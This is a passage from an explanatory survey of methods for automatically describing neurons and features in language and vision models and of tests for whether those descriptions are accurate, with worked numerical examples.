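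A low score can mean that the explainer did badly or that the neuron has no simple description. In an experiment from the 2023 paper, which Atkinson and Feucht summarise, Bills and colleagues looked for directions (weighted mixtures of neurons) that would be easy to describe. They wrote a description of a random direction, adjusted the direction so that its activations came closer to the simulator's predictions, and repeated the two steps. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The explainer and simulator could evidently do well on a suitable target. But Bills and colleagues adjusted these directions to score well, so the result does not show that GPT-2 XL uses them.

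The descriptions cover only what activates a neuron, not what effect the neuron has. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or counting sentences. Huang and colleagues tested some of the best-scoring descriptions on new sentences and found that a high score doesn't guarantee that a description correctly identifies even what activates the neuron.

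### Many candidates and small fine-tuned models

Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, used a revised procedure to describe all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta. The model has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons in each.

These neurons are gated, so Choi and colleagues wrote two descriptions for each, one for its positive activations and one for its negative ones. For example, one neuron had its most negative activations in passages about places on the US west coast, such as Portland and Puget Sound, and its most positive ones in passages that mention the east coast. A description of only its positive activations would have missed the west coast.

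The largest change was to write many descriptions and keep the best. For each neuron and sign, the explainer wrote 25 candidates, each based on a different sample of 10 to 20 top passages. The simulator then scored all the candidates on separate text, made up of 20 top passages and 5 random ones. Choi and colleagues show five candidates for neuron 8883 in layer 31, shortened here:

| Candidate description | Score |
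|---|---|
| Terms from technical information or official documents | 0.01 |
| Particular technical or context-specific terms | 0.04 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially A and B | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |

The neuron's top passages include a software bug report, a legal notice and a remark in Italian about black holes. Their subjects are unrelated, but the bug report contains "NOTABUG" and the Italian passage contains "stabilito", which both include the letters "tab". Four of the five candidate descriptions missed this pattern, so a single attempt would probably have produced a useless description.

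Choi and colleagues had 25 candidate descriptions for each of the two signs of 458,752 neurons, or about 23 million descriptions to score, which is too many for a large simulator. They instead fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to output an activation level directly at each token. Ideally, they would have trained it on real activations paired with accurate descriptions, but the project was still trying to produce those descriptions. They therefore trained one simulator on randomly chosen candidates, used it to pick the best candidates for a new sample of neurons, and trained the final simulator on those.

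They improved the explainer in a similar way. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, and the team then fine-tuned it to produce the winning ones. An explainer without this training needed about 150 candidates to match the fine-tuned one's score with 50. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote all the descriptions in the database. The team later trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama explainer on some of the results, and it scored slightly higher.

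The explainer did better with ordinary running text in which the active tokens were marked than with a list of tokens and numbers. It did worse when the prompt contained more sample answers or asked for step-by-step reasoning. Choi and colleagues suspect that both additions make the candidate descriptions more alike, which leaves less to choose from.

For comparison, one of the team wrote descriptions for 100 random neurons, with access to the simulator's scores. The automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. With a larger simulator that had no special training, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34. The automatic descriptions scored higher with both simulators, but the explainer had 25 attempts per neuron and the person made about three. The drop from 0.61 to 0.38 shows how much a score depends on the simulator. The model under study, the text and the simulator all changed between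 2023 and 2024, so the rise from 0.151 to 0.61 can't be read as a fourfold improvement in the descriptions.

Researchers still use the Transluce system. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), for example, uses it to classify the neurons that are active when the model answers moral questions, but acknowledges that nobody verified the individual descriptions on those questions. This gap matters because Choi and colleagues themselves report "bible" neurons that are active on text unrelated to the Bible.

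### Top activations or the whole range

Both procedures describe a neuron from its highest activations. Take an imaginary neuron whose activation depends only on the kind of passage:

| Kind of passage | Activation | Passages per 10,000 | Share of total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football reports | 10 | 20 | 7% |
| Other sports reports | 6 | 200 | 41% |
| Weather reports | 3 | 500 | 52% |
| Everything else | 0 | 9,280 | 0% |

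The top 20 passages are all football reports, so an explainer that sees only these will probably write "football reports". That description fits the strongest activations but covers only 7% of the total.

Scoring is unlikely to reveal the problem if it uses the same kind of sample. With 20 top passages and 5 random ones, there is a 69% chance that the neuron is inactive on all the random ones. In that case, "football reports" and "sports reports" both predict every activation perfectly, so they get the same score.

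The alternative is to sample from the whole range of activations, as *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does for SAE features. It divides the documents that activate a feature into equal-sized bins, from weakest to strongest, and adds a bin of documents that don't activate it. The explainer gets a few snippets from each bin and writes a description of at most 20 words. A language model then uses the description to predict which bin each of 50 documents came from, so a description that fits only the top bin should do badly.

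Suppose we use three bins for the imaginary neuron. It is active on 720 passages, so each bin holds 240, and the top bin has 20 football reports, 200 other sports reports and 20 weather reports. If the explainer gets three passages from this bin, there is a 77% chance that none is about football. The likely description is now "sports and weather reports", which covers almost all of the neuron's activity but leaves out football, its strongest trigger. For this neuron, the best approach would be to show the explainer both the very top passages and a sample from each bin, labeled separately.

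Choi and colleagues recognise this limitation in their own database. They sometimes found that a neuron mattered for an answer at an activation well below its top range, where the description may not apply. Neurons that respond to several kinds of text are also difficult to describe briefly. *DUNE* (2026) examines a neuron in a small Gemma model that responds to both web styling and conversational prose. Even with examples of both, a single short description has to either list the two or use a vague phrase that covers them. Another neuron in the same layer responds to mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet scored 0.93 on the paper's automatic test of interpretability.

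### Describe-and-Dissect

For image models, an early method called MILAN trained a captioning model on descriptions that people had written for 20,000 neurons. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, argue that such a model becomes unreliable on neurons unlike those in its training data. Their own method, Describe-and-Dissect, needs no training because it combines existing models:

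1. Crop the most activating images to capture where the activation occurs, and add the crops to the probing dataset.
2. Caption the top images with an image-to-text model, then ask GPT-3.5 Turbo for five descriptions of what most of the captions have in common.
3. Generate ten new images for each description, run all 50 through the network, and rank them by the neuron's activation.

The method chooses among the five descriptions mainly by these ranks. It takes the five best ranks for each description, squares them and averages the squares, and a lower average is better. Suppose the best images for "swimming shark" rank 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, while those for "blue water" rank 3, 6, 8, 9 and 12. The averages are 19 and 67, so "swimming shark" does better on this measure. The final score also depends on how closely the generated images resemble the neuron's original top images.

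Generating images helps separate things that always occur together in the probing dataset, such as the dogs and leashes in the *CLIP-Dissect* example. A neuron's response to new pictures of dogs without leashes would show which of the two it detects, as long as the image generator draws them correctly.

Describe-and-Dissect can also name a combination such as "swimming shark", for which a fixed list may have only "shark" or "water". In a large study, human raters were more than twice as likely to pick its descriptions as those of the best competing method. The project's page *Quantitative Evaluations* reports smaller and less even gains on the last layer of a classifier, where the right label for each neuron is the name of its class. Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions were closer to the class name than MILAN's by 0.18 on one similarity measure but by only 0.008 on another.

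The method is less precise in other ways. It looks for what most captions have in common, so a trigger that appears in only a few of the top images is usually left out. Anything the captions omit is also lost. A free-form description does not mark particular pixels, so there is no direct equivalent of the IoU in Network Dissection.

*MAIA*, which Atkinson and Feucht also summarise, lets a language model design experiments. The model can retrieve the images that most activate a neuron, generate or edit others, observe the neuron's activations, and choose what to try next. For artificial neurons with known functions, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to those written by people.

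Some recent work on images returns to the simpler, text-based procedure. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a language model gets captions of image patches and a unit's activation on each patch, and writes a description of the unit. A simulator then predicts activations from that description. One SAE unit had an activation of 5 on a patch of grass and 6 on a patch of sky. The captions mention colours, shapes and a peaceful atmosphere, but if the unit responds to a visual pattern that they leave out, the language model cannot find it.

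### Semantic regexes

Ordinary language is often vague or wordy. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replace it with a small formal language, loosely modelled on the regular expressions that programmers use to search text. Its main parts are these:

| Part | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string | "color" only |
| Lexeme | Any form of a word | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
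| Field | Any word or phrase in a category | "red", "blue" |
| Context | A pattern, but only within a given subject | "Green Party" but not "green apple" |

A description can put parts in sequence, offer alternatives, or mark a part as optional. For example, `[:field political title:][:field last name:]` describes a feature that responds to politicians' surnames after their titles.

The explainer is again a language model that reads top passages, but its prompt also includes the rules of the language. Boggust and colleagues tested the method on SAE features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, not on neurons. They compared it with two methods that write free-text descriptions, one based on the 2023 procedure and one on *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). The structured descriptions were about as accurate overall as the free-text ones, although statistical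 tests confirmed this for only some combinations of measure and model.

The structured descriptions were much shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for the two kinds of free text. They were also more consistent. When the explainer described the same feature from different samples of text, its structured descriptions were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the free-text methods. This consistency helps in finding duplicate features. For example, two features in different layers of Gemma both respond to the word "Advertisement". Their structured descriptions are the same, but one free-text description mentions the word and the other mentions "advertisement markers".

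Boggust and colleagues asked 24 AI experts to read descriptions of features and, for each, write three phrases that should activate the feature and one similar phrase that should not. On 9 of 12 features, the participants did at least as well with the structured descriptions as with the free ones. For example, one feature responds to times followed by "p.m.". The structured description contains "p.m." as an exact string, and everyone who read it included "p.m.", but one person who read the free description wrote about the evening in general and left it out. The researchers had selected features for which both descriptions were accurate, so the study measures how well people understand accurate descriptions, not how often the methods produce them.

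The structured language defines the boundary of a word or phrase more precisely but can lose the context. A feature that activates on days of the week within full sentences got the description `[:field days of the week:]`. Many participants responded with a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly, while the wordier free description led them to write longer phrases. Another feature activates on the names of famous musicians, but its description, `[:field musician:]`, wrongly suggests that "guitarist" would activate it.

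Highly polysemantic features are harder to describe. The language can join two unrelated triggers with "or", but the description of a feature with many triggers becomes a long list of words and punctuation marks that explains little. Nobody has yet tested this method on neurons, but the results may well be worse because neurons are more often polysemantic than SAE features are supposed to be.

### Other evidence and other units

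Several methods from the second half of 2026 give the explainer more than activating text. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also includes the output tokens associated with a feature. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes features of a model that handles images and text, and includes attention heatmaps for five top examples. In early results, adding the heatmaps typically raised the descriptions' F1 score, a measure of how well they separate activating examples from others, by about 0.2.

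*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to describe small groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B from the effects of ablating them. This explainer model gets up to 100 examples, each with the end of a prompt, the actual next token, and Llama's three most likely predictions before and after the ablation. It writes a one-sentence summary, an account of the effect, and a description of a typical prompt. The prompt description is detailed enough that researchers can write similar prompts and repeat the ablation, which makes the explanation easier to check.

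Natural language autoencoders describe a model's whole residual-stream vector at one token, not the function of a neuron. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two copies of a language model to do this (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The verbalizer turns the vector into a written description, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Both first train on summaries of the passage that produced the vector, and reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow accurate rebuilding. The finished systems captured 60–80% of the variance. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme, and the description for the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit". The team changed the rabbit references to mouse ones, rebuilt the vector from both versions,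 and added the difference to the model's residual stream. This changed the rhyme about half the time. The descriptions also contain false details, such as the name of a king who does not appear in a passage about his dynasty, so the team trusts claims more when they recur across neighbouring tokens.

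## Testing whether a description is right

A description of a neuron is a claim about which inputs activate it, so researchers can test it on inputs the explainer never saw. These tests range from human ratings of images to correlations between the neuron's activations and a simulator's predictions. Some of the most common tests cannot detect a whole class of errors.

### Activations and concept labels

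Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that almost all of these tests have the same form. The score is a function of two lists: the neuron's activation on each input and the concept's label for each input.

This framework, called NeuronEval, covers 19 earlier studies. They differ in the metric that compares the lists, the source of the concept labels, the probing dataset, and whether an item in the list is a whole input, a token or a pixel. Network Dissection compares pixels, uses human labels, and measures the match with IoU. OpenAI's method compares tokens, treats the simulator's predictions as the labels, and uses correlation.

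The choice of metric matters even in a tiny example. Suppose there are six images, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that is active only on the three pets. Oikarinen and colleagues compare four descriptions of it:

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

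Recall here means the share of activating inputs that show the concept, and precision means the share of inputs with the concept that activate the neuron. Papers that treat the neuron as a detector of the concept swap the two names. A description can have perfect recall and still be too broad, like "animal", or have perfect precision and still be too narrow, like "dog" or "cat". Only IoU ranks "pet" above all three.

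In the rater studies for Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect, people saw a neuron's top images and judged whether a description fitted them. This effectively measures only recall. For example, a rater who sees two dogs and a cat has no reason to reject "animal", even if the neuron doesn't respond to other animals.

### Two sanity checks

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two checks that any metric should pass. Both start with concept labels that fit a neuron well and then damage them, which should lower the score. The missing-labels check deletes each positive label with a probability of one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels check adds positive labels to random inputs until their number roughly doubles, which imitates a description that is too broad.

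Here is what happens to an imaginary neuron that has an activation of 1 on 10 of 100,000 inputs and 0 on the rest:

| Metric | Correct labels | Half deleted | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.9999 |
| Difference in mean activation | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.5 |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
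| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy barely changes because nearly all of it comes from the 99,980 or more inputs on which the neuron is inactive and the label is 0. The difference in mean activation, the simplest way to fill in a concept profile, is insensitive only to missing labels, because the five inputs that lose their label barely raise the average of the unlabelled group. A profile built on this measure can therefore score "black cat" as high as "cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats.

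Oikarinen and colleagues ran both checks on real neurons from image and language models and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. To pass, a metric had to fall by more than 0.001 (on a scale where its full range is 1) for over 90% of neurons in every version of the test. The 18 metrics fell into these groups:

| Result | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Pass both checks | Correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1, IoU |
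| Weak on descriptions that are too narrow | Precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC, difference in mean activation |
| Weak on descriptions that are too broad | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, and both kinds of correlation on a sample with many top activations |
| Weak on both | Accuracy, Spearman (rank) correlation |
| Inconclusive | WPMI, inverse AUPRC |

AUC and AUPRC summarise how well the labels separate active from inactive inputs across all thresholds. The inverse versions swap the roles of labels and activations. WPMI is a measure from information theory.

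Most of the failures come from rare concepts. For neurons active on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall passes the extra-labels check, but many neurons and nearly all SAE features are active far less often. Oikarinen and colleagues got almost the same results when they used real broader categories instead of random extra labels.

### Samples with too many top activations

Correlation passes both checks if the inputs are sampled uniformly at random, but simulation scoring usually takes half of its inputs from those that activate the neuron most. With this top-and-random sampling, extra labels lowered the correlation for only 60% of real neurons, compared with 99.9% under uniform sampling.

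Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is described as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's five top passages would all contain "2000". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", there is only a 0.5% chance that the five random passages include it. If they don't, the description can get a perfect score. Across the whole body of text, the correlation between the predicted and actual activity would be about 0.71 if the two years were equally common.

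A sample weighted towards a neuron's highest activations can also hide that a description is too narrow, as in the football example in the previous section. Transluce's samples are weighted even more heavily towards high activations than OpenAI's.

Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the metrics on neurons whose function we already know, such as those in the last layer of a classifier. They scored every neuron-description pair and measured how consistently correct pairs scored above incorrect ones, from about 0 (guessing) to 1. Correlation did best at 0.88, but top-and-random sampling reduced this to 0.66, slightly below recall (0.67). Cosine similarity reached 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and F1 and IoU 0.81. Precision reached 0.80 despite failing a sanity check, so a metric can be fairly good at picking the right description from a list and still fail to detect when a description is too narrow.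 Cosine similarity nearly matches correlation, but it changes when a constant is added to all of a neuron's activations, so correlation on an unbiased sample is the best default.

### Errors in the OpenAI descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the OpenAI descriptions that had a score of at least 0.8. They looked for two kinds of error, and built a set of sentences for each:

- **False alarms.** GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. If the neuron stayed inactive on the phrase, the description was wrong about it.
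- **Misses.** The team searched a large body of text for phrases that did activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each fitted the description. If it did not, the description had missed it.

The team checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the rest. On average, the descriptions had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, which gave an F1 of 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero. One neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

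Within this group, the OpenAI score did not predict the quality of a description, as its correlation with F1 was −0.1. However, all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect over such a narrow range. The test is also strict because it counts every activation above zero, while a description written from a neuron's strongest activations is not meant to cover its weak ones.

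Huang and colleagues also trained a small classifier to combine activations from groups of neurons with similar descriptions. With 16 neurons, F1 rose to 0.73, but 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69. A trained combination of enough neurons can thus predict many concepts, regardless of how those neurons are described.

### One neuron, several datasets

All of these tests depend on the probing dataset, and a dataset can give a neuron a clear meaning that disappears on other text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, describe such a case in BERT, an early language model from Google. Their "neurons" are not MLP neurons but the 768 coordinates of the vector that BERT's final layer produces for a whole sentence. These are the kinds of sentence that most activated neuron 221:

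| Dataset | Top sentences |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Passages from Wikipedia | Historical events, each starting with a date |
| Novels | A character taking an object out of a pocket or bag |

Anyone who had used only one of these datasets would have come away with a confident description.

To measure how common this is, the team collected sets of ten sentences from four datasets: 25 sets of top sentences for neurons, 33 of top sentences for random directions in the same space and 29 of randomly chosen sentences. Two people looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether it was random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Across the four datasets, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

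Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. The datasets occupy separate regions of BERT's vector space, so each one supplies different candidates for the top ten sentences. Similar sentences lie close together in that space, so the top ten within a dataset tend to share a theme, whether or not the neuron represents it. People also differ in how readily they see patterns, with one annotator finding them in 56% of sets and another in 92%.

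The result for random directions is the most damaging because it means a clear pattern among top examples is not evidence that a unit is special. This may be less of a problem for MLP neurons. BERT's sentence vector resembles the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect its coordinates to be more meaningful than other directions. In Network Dissection, by contrast, rotating a layer removed most of the matches.

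Some patterns in BERT did hold up across datasets. The team divided each neuron's range into five steps and counted how often common words appeared at each step. Within a single dataset, 23–30% of word-neuron pairs showed a steady rise or fall, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. In all four datasets, 1.9% of pairs did so, which is still far above chance. Testing a description on several datasets is the obvious way to separate patterns that hold generally from those specific to particular datasets.

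### Cheaper automatic scores

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator has to predict a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues developed five other scores in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They designed the scores for SAE features, but all five also work for neurons.

| Score | How it works | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A language model reads the description and decides whether each passage activates the unit | Whether the description identifies the right contexts |
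| Fuzzing | The model sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are right | Whether it identifies the right tokens |
| Surprisal | A model's predictions of each passage are compared with and without the description | Whether it makes activating text easier to predict |
| Embedding | A small model turns the description and the passages into vectors and compares them | Whether it resembles activating text |
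| Intervention | A model reads text generated while the unit is altered | Whether it describes the unit's effect |

Detection and fuzzing can give usefully different results for the same description. For example, a neuron might respond to the word "bank" only in passages about rivers. The description "the word 'bank'" should do well on fuzzing, because it picks out the right token in activating passages, but in a detection test it will wrongly match passages about money. The description "texts about rivers" should do well on detection and badly on fuzzing.

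Using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to score 100 passages for each of 100,000 features would cost about $590 for detection, $680 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. Embedding would cost about $50. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted particular passages. Fuzzing agreed best with these ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). Surprisal (0.34) and embedding (0.32) agreed much less, so they are better suited to a quick first screening.

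Detection still depends on which inactive passages the tester chooses. If they are random, few will contain the word "bank", and the test will rarely reveal the mistake about money. Boggust and colleagues note that detection, fuzzing and similar tests favour descriptions that are slightly too broad. They pair these tests with one in which a model writes new text from the description and the tester checks whether the text activates the unit. This test favours descriptions that are slightly too narrow. A description that does well on both kinds of test is more likely to have the right scope.

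A recent study casts doubt on scores for individual units. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 SAE features in each of two language models and repeated the process with one part changed at a time. They then calculated what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. A share of 0.75 or more counts as good, and below 0.5 as poor:

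| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Source of the text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Each table cell lists the result for Pythia-160M first, then Apertus-8B. Randomly redrawing passages from the same source changed the ranking of features almost completely, and the ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores overlapped between draws little more than expected by chance. Average scores were more stable, with Pythia's mean detection score staying between 0.66 and 0.69 across four sources of text.

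van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on fuzzing alone, because rewording a description changed its score so much. That sits awkwardly with fuzzing's good agreement with human ratings, but the two studies asked different questions. A score can track human judgement across a set of features and still be noisy for any one of them. Some of the noise is ordinary sampling error, which more passages per feature would reduce.

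### Human raters

People can apply the stricter tests too, if they label individual inputs instead of judging a neuron's top examples as a group, but this is expensive. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that labelling a whole image dataset for one description, with three raters per image, would cost about $600.

Raters also make mistakes, about 13% of the time in the trial, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images show a lizard and a neuron is active on exactly those. A single rater would correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark 1,287 others. The correlation between the neuron and the labels would be about 0.21, even though "lizard" is a perfect description.

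Oikarinen and colleagues reduce both problems. To use fewer labels, they mostly show raters the images that affect the correlation most, which are those where the neuron is strongly active and a low-compute image-text model detects the concept. They then reweight the answers so that the estimate is not biased towards these images. This method needed about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling.

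Bayes' rule accounts for raters' mistakes by combining their votes with a prior probability that the concept is present. If the prior is 1% and two of three raters see a lizard, the probability of a lizard is only 6%, whereas a majority vote would count it as certain. If all three see one, the probability is 75%. Using Bayes' rule reduced the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five, and the cost of the full study fell from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

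The study compared popular methods on two image models. Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", performed best overall. It beat newer methods based on language models, including Describe-and-Dissect, which raters had preferred when they saw only the images that most activated each neuron. The ranking of methods therefore depends on whether the test covers the whole range of activations. Linear Explanations came from the same research group as the study, so an independent replication would be valuable, although the group also worked on Describe-and-Dissect.

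### Predicting what a neuron does

Every test so far, apart from the intervention score, measures how well a description predicts activations. A description can pass all these tests and still be useless for predicting what happens when someone steers the neuron. Few studies check this. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists ten studies that used correlation with a simulator, seven that used human ratings and three that used interventions or steering.

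Huang and colleagues ran a causal test on the OpenAI descriptions. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If certain neurons carry the year, then replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". The team used tasks of this kind for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which between them cover about 80,000 of the descriptions. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. For each one, they replaced the activations of a growing share of a layer's neurons, chosen in one of three ways:

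- The neurons whose descriptions matched the concept with the highest scores had about the same effect as random neurons on most tasks. Numbers were the exception, where they did somewhat better.
- Random neurons served as the baseline.
- The neurons whose activations correlated best with the concept in the test sentences had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the effect of the whole layer.

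The strong result for correlated neurons shows that the descriptions were partly at fault, because they missed more influential neurons. Even so, these groups contained hundreds of neurons, and the team found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer as expected.

One reason for such failures is that a network can encode information in a neuron without using it for the task. Another is that some units are easier to describe by what they cause than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found an SAE feature that makes Gemma 2 9B write words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Such a description would have to summarise everything the model does to predict that one of these words comes next.

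Their intervention score compares text the model writes normally with text it writes while someone alters the feature. A second model reads each text separately, and the score is how much higher, on average, the log-probability it assigns to the description is after the altered text than after the normal text. A strong enough intervention can force the model to repeat one word, which is trivial to describe, so they compare features only at equal intervention strength. Features with high fuzzing scores, which measure how well a description predicts activations, tended to have slightly lower intervention scores, so fuzzing scores would be a poor way to choose features to steer.

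*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) supports this conclusion with features from the Gemma 2 models. It compares the tokens that a feature's output direction favours most with two kinds of text. The input score measures how well these tokens match the text that activates the feature, and the output score measures how well they match what the model writes when steered with it. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the topic.

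Steering can also affect other units. It adds a multiple α of the unit's output direction d to the residual stream, and another unit's activation φ then changes by roughly

Δφ ≈ α (∇φ · d)

where ∇φ is the gradient of φ with respect to the stream. Suppose that d is (1, 0), the other unit's gradient is (0.6, 0.8) and α is 5. The other unit's activation rises by 3, although nothing in the text has changed. A description of the steered unit gives no warning of this. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses this approximation to choose which measurements might predict side effects, but presents it only as motivation, since it holds only for small changes.

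Larger changes can have effects that are hard to anticipate. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) steers a feature described as "mentions of tennis and related terms" while a model continues the phrase "My favorite sport is". Without steering, the model named baseball. At a strength of 1, it named soccer and did not mention tennis. It wrote about tennis only at a strength of 2.

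## Separating the several functions of one neuron

A polysemantic neuron needs several descriptions, so someone has to decide where one function ends and the next begins. Some methods split the neuron's activation into ranges, while others sort the inputs that activate it into groups. The next section covers a third option, splitting the neuron by its weights.

### Neurons that matter for several concepts

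Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, measured how often the same neuron is important for different classes of text. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the hidden state (the residual stream after a given layer), not MLP neurons. For each class, they ranked the coordinates by average absolute activation and called the top 30% salient. On IMDB, one of their datasets, the salient sets for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60% in GPT-2.

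Two sets of this size would overlap somewhat by chance. GPT-2's hidden state has 768 coordinates, so each set contains about 230, and two random sets would share about 69. That is 30% of either set, or 18% of the coordinates that appear in at least one. The paper does not define how it measures overlap, but 60% is at least twice the chance level by either measure.

The excess over chance still doesn't show that the shared coordinates are polysemantic. A coordinate whose value is close to 50 on every text will rank as salient for both classes, even though it carries no information about either. A coordinate that responds to film reviews in general will also be in both sets, though it has a single coherent function. To rule out these cases, we would need to know how many of the shared coordinates are just as active on unrelated text.

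### One range for each concept

Haider and colleagues then plotted each coordinate's activations separately for each class. The plots were roughly bell-shaped, and for the most salient coordinates the bells for different classes often had different centres. Their method, NeuronLens, therefore assigns each concept a range of activations:

range = [μ − τσ, μ + τσ]

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activation on texts with the concept, and τ sets the width. An intervention changes the activation only when it falls inside the range. To erase a concept, for example, NeuronLens sets activations in its range to zero and leaves the others alone.

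Suppose a neuron's activation has a mean of 2 on sports texts and 5 on business texts, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. If both distributions are normal, erasing sports has these effects:

| Method | Activations set to zero | Sports texts affected | Business texts affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range with τ = 1 | 1 to 3 | 68% | 2% |
| Range with τ = 2.5 | −0.5 to 4.5 | 99% | 31% |
| Masking the whole neuron | All | 100% | 100% |

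A narrow range spares business texts but misses a third of the sports texts. Haider and colleagues mostly used τ = 2.5. In a test on GPT-2, accuracy on the target class stopped falling at about τ = 2.4, and accuracy on other classes started to drop above 2.7.

They erased one class at a time and measured how well the model could still classify texts. This table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. AG-News has four classes of news story, and DBpedia has 14 classes of encyclopedia article.

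| Model and dataset | Target class, whole neurons | Target class, ranges | Other classes, whole neurons | Other classes, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG-News | −27.1 | −26.1 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| GPT-2, AG-News | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBpedia | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AG-News | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DBpedia | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

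Masking ranges erased the target class about as well as masking whole neurons, and it did less harm to the other classes in GPT-2 and Llama. In GPT-2 on AG-News, however, the model's confidence in the other classes fell more with ranges (22 points) than with whole neurons (16 points). Masking ranges also did less damage to Llama's general ability to predict text, raising its perplexity (lower is better) from 7.0 to about 8, compared with about 12 for whole neurons. But the method was far from precise in Llama, where erasing one DBpedia class by ranges still reduced accuracy on the other classes by two thirds.

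Much of the advantage follows from how the method works. At τ = 2.5, a range includes about 99% of the target class's activations, so on those texts the intervention is almost the same as masking the whole neuron. On other texts, it changes no more activations than masking would. The results therefore show that the classes have different distributions, but not that each range is a separate function of the neuron. They also come from intervening on 30–50% of a layer's coordinates at once, so they don't show what any single coordinate does.

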